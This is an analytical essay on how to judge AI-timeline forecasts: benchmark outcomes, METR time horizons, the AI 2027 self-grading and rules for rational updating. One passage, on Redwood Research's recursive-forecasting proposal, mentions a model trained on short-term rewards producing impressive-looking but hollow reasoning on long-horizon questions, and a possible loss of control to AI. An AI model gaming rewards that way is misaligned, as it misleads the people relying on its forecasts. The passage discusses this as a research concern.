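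The experts' lead on AI also did not extend to every other subject. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts' forecasts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The climate experts were presumably not the same people as the AI experts, so this error doesn't show that the AI experts were too optimistic about technology in general. Over all the resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so looking only at the AI questions exaggerates the difference in their skill.

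Individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. But people with very different AI timelines can all extend the same trend in scores, and the trend doesn't show which score would amount to transformative AI.

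The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so knowing who did best on the first 38 questions can't settle the argument about the far future. This is limited evidence about timelines, because the long-term forecasts concerned catastrophe by 2100, and someone can expect AI soon and still think it safe. The accuracy scores came partly from questions about hydrogen and bioweapons, and with so few questions, luck affected them a lot, which pushes any correlation towards zero. With 169 participants, the institute would usually miss a true correlation weaker than about 0.15.

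A more basic problem is that the correlation describes forecasters, not how benchmark results bear on the arrival date. A gold medal could be strong evidence for early arrival even if the few people who foresaw it disagreed widely about extinction.

### The same benchmark forecasts with different dates

A later survey comes closer to the comparison needed for a likelihood ratio, because its respondents forecast both benchmark scores and arrival dates. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, recruited mostly by the publication AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Epoch AI reviewed the results.

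| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, with 1 a strong human result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

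Unlike the 2022 group, this group was roughly right about benchmarks, but it was less accurate about outcomes outside the tests. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey caused part of the error, but many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in the year, when it grew about 4.8-fold.

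Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead was not statistically significant. If the forecasts fairly reflect what each view implied, the 2025 results were about equally probable under both views, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

Epoch AI illustrates a deeper disagreement by comparing Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the image recognition study described in the previous section. Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, while Erdil has argued publicly that AGI is decades away. They could still make identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores. Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide than Lifland does to progress towards machines that can replace workers, so he would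 conclude from the same score that more progress is still needed.

An arrival date has two parts: the date when models reach some benchmark score, and the time from then to the event. If Lifland and Erdil agree on the first part, each benchmark score reached on schedule has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between their forecasts, so even a hundred such results would not narrow their disagreement. Evidence on the second part has to come from other sources, such as revenue or the share of real work that firms give to AI. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict. Revenue, however, grew faster than either group expected.

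### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is an attempt to give scores a meaning outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR proposed it, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

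P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

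Cotra's effective horizon length, the H in her formula, differs from METR's h. H describes how slow the feedback is during training, while h is the length of task that the finished model can do. Her short horizons run up to 17 minutes, her medium ones up to about 12 days and her long ones up to 32 years. A METR horizon of 12 hours lies in the medium range, but the model may have reached it mostly by training on short horizons. If training on next-word prediction, with some practice on longer tasks, is enough for a day's programming, that is some evidence for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, whose median requirement is 300 times lower than that of the medium one.

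Suppose a judge decides that AI completing day-long software tasks by 2026 had a probability of 60% if the short-horizon anchor is right, 30% if the medium one is and 15% if the long one is. If the other anchors' weights stay the same, Cotra's weights of 15%, 30% and 20% for these three become about 28%, 28% and 9%. With the anchors ranked by their medians, the middle of the whole distribution still falls in the medium-horizon anchor, though in its lower part. The three likelihoods may be too far apart, because Cotra thought that training on short horizons would probably be enough for routine programming, so success at it was partly expected whichever anchor is right.

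METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. With a larger set of tasks and more recent models, the estimated doubling time since 2024 was closer to three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can master the benchmarks without becoming AGI, the fast pace is temporary, or AGI will come in the late 2020s. Another year of fast growth would weaken the second explanation, but it would not help anyone choose between the other two, which is where Erdil and Lifland disagree.

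The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's.

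Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that nearly all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may exaggerate progress while models were in the 2 to 30 minute range, but it can't explain the growth since August 2025, when METR measured GPT-5 above that range, at 2 hours 17 minutes.

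A missed milestone can also be evidence about the arrival date, as it was when GPT-5 came out. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. The horizon actually doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump that the fastest scenarios required, and Greenblatt revised his timelines accordingly.

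### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's recent forecasts resolve within months. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she went higher in case the recent acceleration was real.

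In February METR estimated that the next model, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. All three of Cotra's figures for December lie inside that interval, so the measurement alone was compatible with either modest progress since Opus 4.5 or a horizon already well past her 80th percentile. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put more weight on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that it expected to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four of those reliably. By March she guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

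Cotra also doubted that the measure would mean much at that length. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project usually breaks down into shorter pieces. If long projects are mostly bundles of short tasks, AI agents that can reliably do two weeks' work might handle projects of any size, and the horizon would rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. She expected this to work only in part, since dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task.

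By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, which is less than Cotra's median of 24 hours for December. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest measurement on 20 November, adding tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially while work that needs judgment lags behind. Wiblin's review reported that the best models were often completing tasks of 12 to 24 hours as early as July, so Cotra's median looks too low.

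Cotra's January post contained ten further predictions, two in each of five fields. In each field, she gave about an 80% chance that AI could do the easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance that it could do the harder one. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored the predictions as of 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
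| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
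| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and she did not automatically raise that figure because of the other results. One reason was that she had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Fast progress on them was therefore fairly probable whether or not automated research was close.

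### Checkpoints fixed in advance

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, went further and described the whole path, with dated predictions along the way. In its scenario, AI automates coding at the beginning of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The method is to write down a detailed trajectory, later measure how fast reality has moved along it, and then stretch or compress the rest of the forecast to match.

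Progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario put the start of the rapid phase 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, those 21 months become 32, so the rapid phase would start at the end of 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computation and staff gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The predictions had dates and numbers, which left no room to explain away misses. The forecast had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

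Even with fixed checkpoints, scoring the forecast required judgment. The 65% is an average over categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the fifteen concerned computation, which was mostly on schedule. The result for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

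The measure of how much AI speeds up AI research did badly for another reason. The AI Futures Project had since lowered its estimate of where the measure stood in early 2025, and it accepted in replies to readers that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The measure looked well behind in February but may have caught up by November. *AI 2027* has AI making research on algorithms 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz reads as several months ahead of the scenario. The two numbers measure different things, since METR's includes causes other than AI and compares the present with a period when AI was already helping.

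A grade of 65% also has to be compared with what a late forecast would have predicted. Someone who expected the rapid phase to begin in 2050, and all the measures to advance in proportion, should have predicted about 7% of the scenario's pace. The 65% grade is strong evidence for an early date over that forecast, but weak evidence against Erdil's view, because he never thought that benchmark progress would track progress toward arrival. For a fair test, forecasters with late dates would need to publish their own checkpoints.

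### Saturated benchmarks and work that is hard to check

A benchmark stops providing evidence once models solve nearly all of it. If one view implies a horizon of 50 hours and another implies 500, both predict full marks on a set of 16-hour tasks, so full marks would give a likelihood ratio of 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now take only months to saturate evaluations that were meant to be hard for years.

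One set of tasks measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its designers forecast a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's model at probably 15 to 40 minutes in September 2026, but calls the estimate rough because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. Extending the trend, a method that no individual forecaster beat in the tournament, would have been off by years here.

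Replacing a saturated benchmark creates the opposite bias. Designers choose new tasks that current models fail, so low scores on a new benchmark are almost guaranteed and are weak evidence for late arrival.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work is the more serious limit. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the result at once, as it can in code, mathematics and most benchmarks. METR's November update included some tasks that a computer can't check this way. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

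Tests on ordinary work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark results.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for AI in their own research with task lengths extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Those in the original *AI 2027* trajectory are more than 100 times either company's.

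Those ratios may overstate the gap, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If 15% of researchers' requests are impossible as stated, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR removes such tasks from its benchmark when it finds them, but real work includes many of them. Still, a gap of thirtyfold or more is too large to dismiss for this reason without data on how many requests were impossible. The gap is also consistent with METR's finding that AI performs substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

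People who disagree about dates also disagree about whether this gap will close soon, so closing it would be a better milestone than another mathematics score. They could, for example, state now how likely METR's researchers are to judge an AI-designed evaluation useful by the end of 2027. If those who expect early arrival said 70% and those who expect late arrival said 25%, success would multiply the odds of early arrival by 2.8 and failure would multiply them by 0.4.

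## What later revisions by the forecasters show

In August 2022, two years after releasing her report, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Whether this means her first number was a mistake depends on her reasons for changing it. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance of rain from 15% on Monday to 35% on Tuesday. If he does so because a new front has appeared on the satellite picture, his Monday forecast was not a mistake, but it was if he discovers that he misread Monday's picture.

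### What a forecaster can expect to believe later

Let p be the probability a forecaster gives today to an event happening by a fixed date, and p′ the probability the same forecaster will give next year. If the forecaster handles evidence rationally,

E[p′] = p

where E is the average over everything the forecaster might learn in the meantime, weighted by how likely each possibility seems today. Anyone who expected a higher average next year would already have a reason to give a higher probability now.

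The rule allows a forecaster to expect large changes, as long as the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities. When her estimate was 15%, Cotra could not consistently have seen an 80% chance that it would be 35% two years later, because her average expected estimate would then be at least 28%. She could have given that rise at most a 43% chance (15/35), and only if she expected to drop to zero otherwise. If she expected to be at 10% otherwise, she had to give the rise a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 10% = 15%. A good forecaster should have surprises of that size fairly often.

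The rule applies to the probability of one event by one date, not to medians, which make up most of the public record. It also can't be used to link forecasts of two different events.

### The revisions and the reasons for them

In a November 2023 dialogue with Kokotajlo and Erdil, Cotra gave a median of 13 years until the automation of 99% of remote jobs, while Kokotajlo gave 4 and Erdil 40. Around January 2025, Cotra wrote that her median for a milestone somewhat short of transformative AI was one or two years later than Greenblatt's, which put it at about 2031 or 2032. Carlsmith added a note to his report in May 2022. The figures for Davidson come from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and the latest figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

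| Date | Forecaster | Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5% | More than 10% |
| August 2022 | Cotra | Transformative AI | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 | 35% by 2036, median about 2040 |
| 2023 | Davidson | Output of the compute model | Median 2053 | Median 2043 |
| November 2023 | Cotra | 99% of remote jobs automatable | – | Median about 2036 |
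| January 2025 | Cotra | Milestone short of transformative AI | – | Median about 2031–32 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median late 2029 | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Median early 2032 | Median mid-2030 |

Cotra's medians get earlier in each row, but each is for a different event, so the table can't show how far she changed her mind after 2022. Davidson's row compares Cotra's model with his extension of it, so he didn't abandon a forecast of his own.

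Timing alone can't explain Carlsmith's change. Raising his probability for the premise about dates from 65% to 100% would raise his overall estimate from 5% to only 7.7%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other five premises.

The most important reason Cotra gave for her 2022 revision was that she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in machine learning would be enough. If people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. She had also come to think that the first transformative models wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made it more plausible that training on short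 horizons, which takes less compute, would be enough. She had seen little evidence that training a model to learn efficiently would take less compute than she had thought.

Someone could have made both arguments in 2020, so the revision is partly an admission of an oversight. Other reasons came from later developments. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted, which pointed to earlier dates. Commercial products built on language models had been slow to arrive, which pointed to later ones.

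The same finding can lead two rational people to move their forecasts in opposite directions. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data. Cotra's method sets the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so needing more data for that size makes training more expensive and the forecast date later. Someone who starts from a fixed level of performance instead would conclude that developers could now reach it at lower cost, and would move the date earlier.

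The AI Futures Project's revisions also mix observation with judgment. The project considers an automated coder to exist once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, with new METR measurements, the project shortened its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that cut alone moves the forecast date for an automated coder about six months earlier, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

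In its next update, the AI Futures Project barely moved its dates but changed the evidence behind them. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. People also disagreed about whether the horizon's growth would accelerate, which could change the date a great deal. So the project added two other guides, the revenue of the leading AI company and the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers, and gave the speed-up the most weight. In the simplest version, if the speed-up is now u, an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, and u − 1 doubles every D months,

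months remaining = D × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give 21 months. The present speed-up, u, is easier to interpret than a time horizon but hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, while Anthropic staff's answers in an April survey averaged 4. With U and D unchanged, u = 1.04 gives 44 months and u = 4 gives 13 months.

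For revenue, the project assumed a steady relation between a model's general ability and its developer's income, then guessed what income would correspond to an automated coder. In the update, the project also specified that its dates were for development as fast as technically feasible, although earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Small differences between the forecasts before and after the update may therefore come from this new condition.

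### Augenblick and Rabin's test

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule on expected probabilities into a statistical test that works even if nobody knows what the right probabilities were. The two economists measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in probability. If a rational forecaster's probability starts at p₀ and ends at p₁, then on average

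sum of squared changes = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

People who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up much more certain. For a single change from p to p′, movement is (p − p′)² and uncertainty goes from p(1 − p) to p′(1 − p′). Movement minus the fall in uncertainty therefore equals (2p − 1)(p − p′), which averages zero because p′ should average p.

Two coin tosses illustrate the equation. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25% and the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

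Cotra's rise from 15% to 35% is a movement of 0.2², or 0.04. A rational forecaster's uncertainty should on average have fallen by that much, but hers rose by 0.10, from 0.1275 to 0.2275. The resulting excess of 0.14 does not by itself show that she updated irrationally, because any rise from a low probability gives a positive excess and any fall gives a negative one. The forecaster described above has one chance in five of rising to 35%, with an excess of 0.14, and otherwise falls to 10%, with an excess of −0.035. Weighted by their chances, these cancel, so a perfectly rational forecaster with these odds would produce Cotra's result one time in five.

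Members of the AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow their forecast. They replied that it should on average, but that it could easily widen the forecast, because evidence for later dates spreads the probability over more years.

A single path can fail the test only by moving far too much. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% should expect a total movement of 0.1275 by the time the outcome is known, so the chance of a movement above 2.55 is less than 5%. Cotra would have to jump between 15% and 35% about 64 times to exceed that.

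A large set of forecasts can show much more. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to forecasts that more than three thousand people made on nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so the excess reflects a habit, not just bad luck. Overreacting to news and forgetting what one knew before both produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little.

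The paper recommends using the test only when the total movement in a data set is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions as large as Cotra's. Those revisions would also have to be real changes of mind, because random noise adds movement without reducing uncertainty, and timeline forecasts contain a lot of noise. Cotra's 2022 forecast, for example, gave about 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, so the yearly probability fell by half after 2026 and then nearly tripled after 2030. When readers pointed out the dip, she answered that the 2026 figure looked a bit high and that she was tempted to move the 10% date to 2027 or 2028, but that such intuitions changed from day to day.

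One panel has enough members, but they all answered the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered it twice, nine months apart. They gave probabilities for how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of all the participants, 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, so the similar percentages suggest that many of the large changes were noise or came from people rethinking their own earlier answers.

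The 264 answers would be enough to do the calculation but not to judge whether the forecasters were rational. A single year of surprising news could push everyone's forecasts the same way, and the excess would then be due more to that year's news than to the forecasters.

### Steady drift towards earlier dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and longtime critic of late timelines, believes that people who keep updating in the same predictable direction are reasoning badly. Gregory Lewis replies in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2023) that a forecaster's current probability only has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster can therefore be much more likely to move up than down, if the falls are larger.

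In Lewis's example, someone in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning that year's French presidential election. Suppose good news for Macron would raise this to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. This is reasonable because a person who thinks Macron will probably win should also think the next poll will probably look good for him. Most of the time, this forecaster's record will show a series of small rises.

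Forecasts for questions with a deadline drift in the same way. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gives an event a 15% chance of happening by 2036, with the same risk every year. There is a 99% chance that the event doesn't happen in the first year, and the forecast then falls to 14.1%. There is a 1% chance that it does happen, and the forecast then rises to 100%. The average, weighted by these chances, is still 15%, but almost everyone who looks at the record will see a slow decline.

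Lewis's argument justifies drift towards the outcome that the forecaster already thinks likely. In 2020, Cotra thought transformative AI would probably not come by 2036, so her probability for that date was more likely to fall than rise, and the argument can't explain why it rose. The rise required either surprising news or a correction, and by her own account it came from both.

A rational forecaster can, however, believe that their median will probably move earlier, because forecasts of AI dates have long late tails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to a fast world, where AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2031 to 2050, and a 40% chance to a slow one, where it is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2051 to 2130. The median is late 2047. Evidence that settles which world this is will move the median nearly seven years earlier in the fast case and more than forty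 years later in the slow case. The forecaster therefore sees a 60% chance that their median will move earlier.

Augenblick and Rabin prove a stronger result about forecasts of an average value. Any series of such forecasts, however erratic, could come from a rational person with some set of beliefs, because nothing limits how large the possible outcomes are. To test such a series, or a list of dates given without probabilities, a judge also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each step.

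The longest public record is Lifland's (2026) list of his own and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Lifland reconstructed Kokotajlo's first two medians from probabilities for 2040. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
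| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2021 Lifland roughly shared Karnofsky's view and gave the same probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100. By July 2022 he had raised his probability for 2036 to about 20% and moved his median ten years earlier, partly because he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. He then moved his median another nineteen years earlier. In 2025, when his team corrected errors in its model, he moved it to a later year.

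Most of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecasts is what the passage of time alone would produce. Someone who gives an event the same chance every year, and learns only that it hasn't happened yet, will always have a median the same number of years ahead. Kokotajlo's median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and just under five years away in January 2026.

Other forecasters reversed direction at about the same times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts more than a dozen of them. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates. Greenblatt, who in August 2025 had put month-long tasks about four years away, also came to expect faster progress in 2026. If forecasters had only been slow to accept the evidence for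 early dates, they should not have moved their dates later in 2025.

Good Bayesians, people who update by the rules of probability, can often predict whether their forecast will next rise or fall, as the Macron example shows, although FutureSearch says they shouldn't be able to. But they should expect the changes to average zero, counting falls as negative.

Repeated movement towards earlier dates can still indicate bias, but a judge would need probabilities for fixed events by fixed dates, on many unrelated questions. If these rose on average, with no large falls to balance the small rises, the forecaster was reacting too slowly. Lewis suggests also checking whether a forecaster's later probabilities on each question are more underconfident than the first ones. On a single question, a long climb only suggests bias. A rational forecaster who starts at 15% has at most a one in five chance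 of reaching 75% before the question resolves, so a climb that high means that either something unlikely happened or 15% was too low.

Short-term forecasts are better evidence of whether a forecaster tends to predict things too early or too late, because they resolve. Around the start of 2025, Cotra wrote that performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had thought a set of benchmarks she helped fund would last two or three years, but they looked likely to last only one to one and a half. Her capability forecasts for 2026 also felt too conservative to her within months. But she had expected AI agents to be booking flights and doing ordinary shopping by the end of 2024, and they weren't good enough for her to use. Since she underestimated progress on benchmarks but expected everyday usefulness too soon, there is no simple way to use her record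 to correct a date for transformative AI.

### Scoring an old forecast against a newer one

A judge who can't wait for the outcome could use a newer forecast in its place. Measured against Cotra's newer 35%, her old 15% has a squared error of 0.04. Davidson's 8% has a squared error of 0.073, if one ignores that it was for a different event.

This method rewards honesty if the newer forecast is rational. A forecaster minimizes the expected value of (p − p′)² by reporting their expected value of p′, which by the rule equals the probability they believe today. But a forecaster who expects the newer forecast to be ten points too high will score best by adding ten points now.

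In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun proposes using a chain of such scores to get honest long-range forecasts from AI models. Arun worries that a model trained on rewards that come soon after it answers may give its best effort on questions that resolve within a month, but produce reasoning that merely looks impressive on questions that take longer to resolve. To forecast a November election, developers would ask the model in August what it will predict in September about its October forecast. They would score the August answer against September's, September's against October's, and October's against the election result. Temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning method, works in much the same way, by training each estimate to match the next.

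The last step is essential because, as Arun notes, without a real outcome the model could predict anything as long as its later predictions agreed. A consistent bias can also accumulate along the chain. If each of five forecasts is two points above the next, and the last is two points above the truth, the first will be ten points too high, although no comparison shows a gap of more than two. Arun expects training to correct this, since every gap reduces the model's reward. A mistake that affects only the final forecast doesn't accumulate, but no earlier comparison can reveal it.

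Forecasts of transformative AI can't yet be scored against the outcome. The event itself may also undermine the scoring, because Arun's method requires developers to control the rewards until the end. The method therefore suits events that happen well before any loss of control to AI. Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. In one of Arun's examples, several laboratories ask whether their rivals will stay cautious, are told they won't, and speed up as a result.

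Human forecasters also adopt one another's views, including the mistaken ones. Cotra wrote in 2025 that she now deferred a lot to engineers at Redwood Research and METR, so her forecast is not fully independent of Greenblatt's, who works at Redwood. Kokotajlo lengthened one of his inputs to the speed-up calculation out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. He was struck that time horizons, speed-up and revenue all gave him about the same date for an automated coder, but the project admits that its members may unconsciously have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had also seen results from the simple speed-up model before he set his own inputs.

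Scoring against later opinion also makes overconfident forecasters look better than they are. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus correctly gives 90%. A forecaster who says 99% on all of them will see the consensus move toward his forecast nine times out of ten, and may look far-sighted. Yet if nine of the events happen and one doesn't, his Brier score is 0.196, worse than the consensus score of 0.180. Someone who gave very early AI dates in 2020 and has since seen other forecasters move toward them could be overconfident in the same way.

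Comparing forecasters with one another may not reveal an error they share. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on large software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised the ratio to around twenty and said that more than a hundred was plausible. Anyone who had deferred to him would have agreed with the earlier figure, and the error became clear only when AI agents completed such tasks.

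## Claims that events have already proved one side right

At the end of 2025, people who knew the history well reached opposite verdicts on the same forecasts. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky (2025) invited readers to refute his view that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs about AI and let them govern its grants. In the discussion, he called his own 2021 critique of Cotra's report "clearly correct in retrospect". A researcher who had worked at an AI safety centre funded by Open Philanthropy disagreed, writing in the comments that on timelines the foundation "looks great in retrospect".

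Looking back is a poor way to judge forecasts, partly because people misremember what they expected. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union how likely various outcomes were, then asked them after the visits to recall their answers. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

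Forecasters also explain their failures away. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that political experts whose forecasts had failed said that they had been almost right, that only the timing was off, that the conditions they had set were never met, or that they had made "the right mistake" because erring the other way would have been worse. Any of these explanations may be true, but experts whose forecasts succeeded rarely volunteered that they had been almost wrong.

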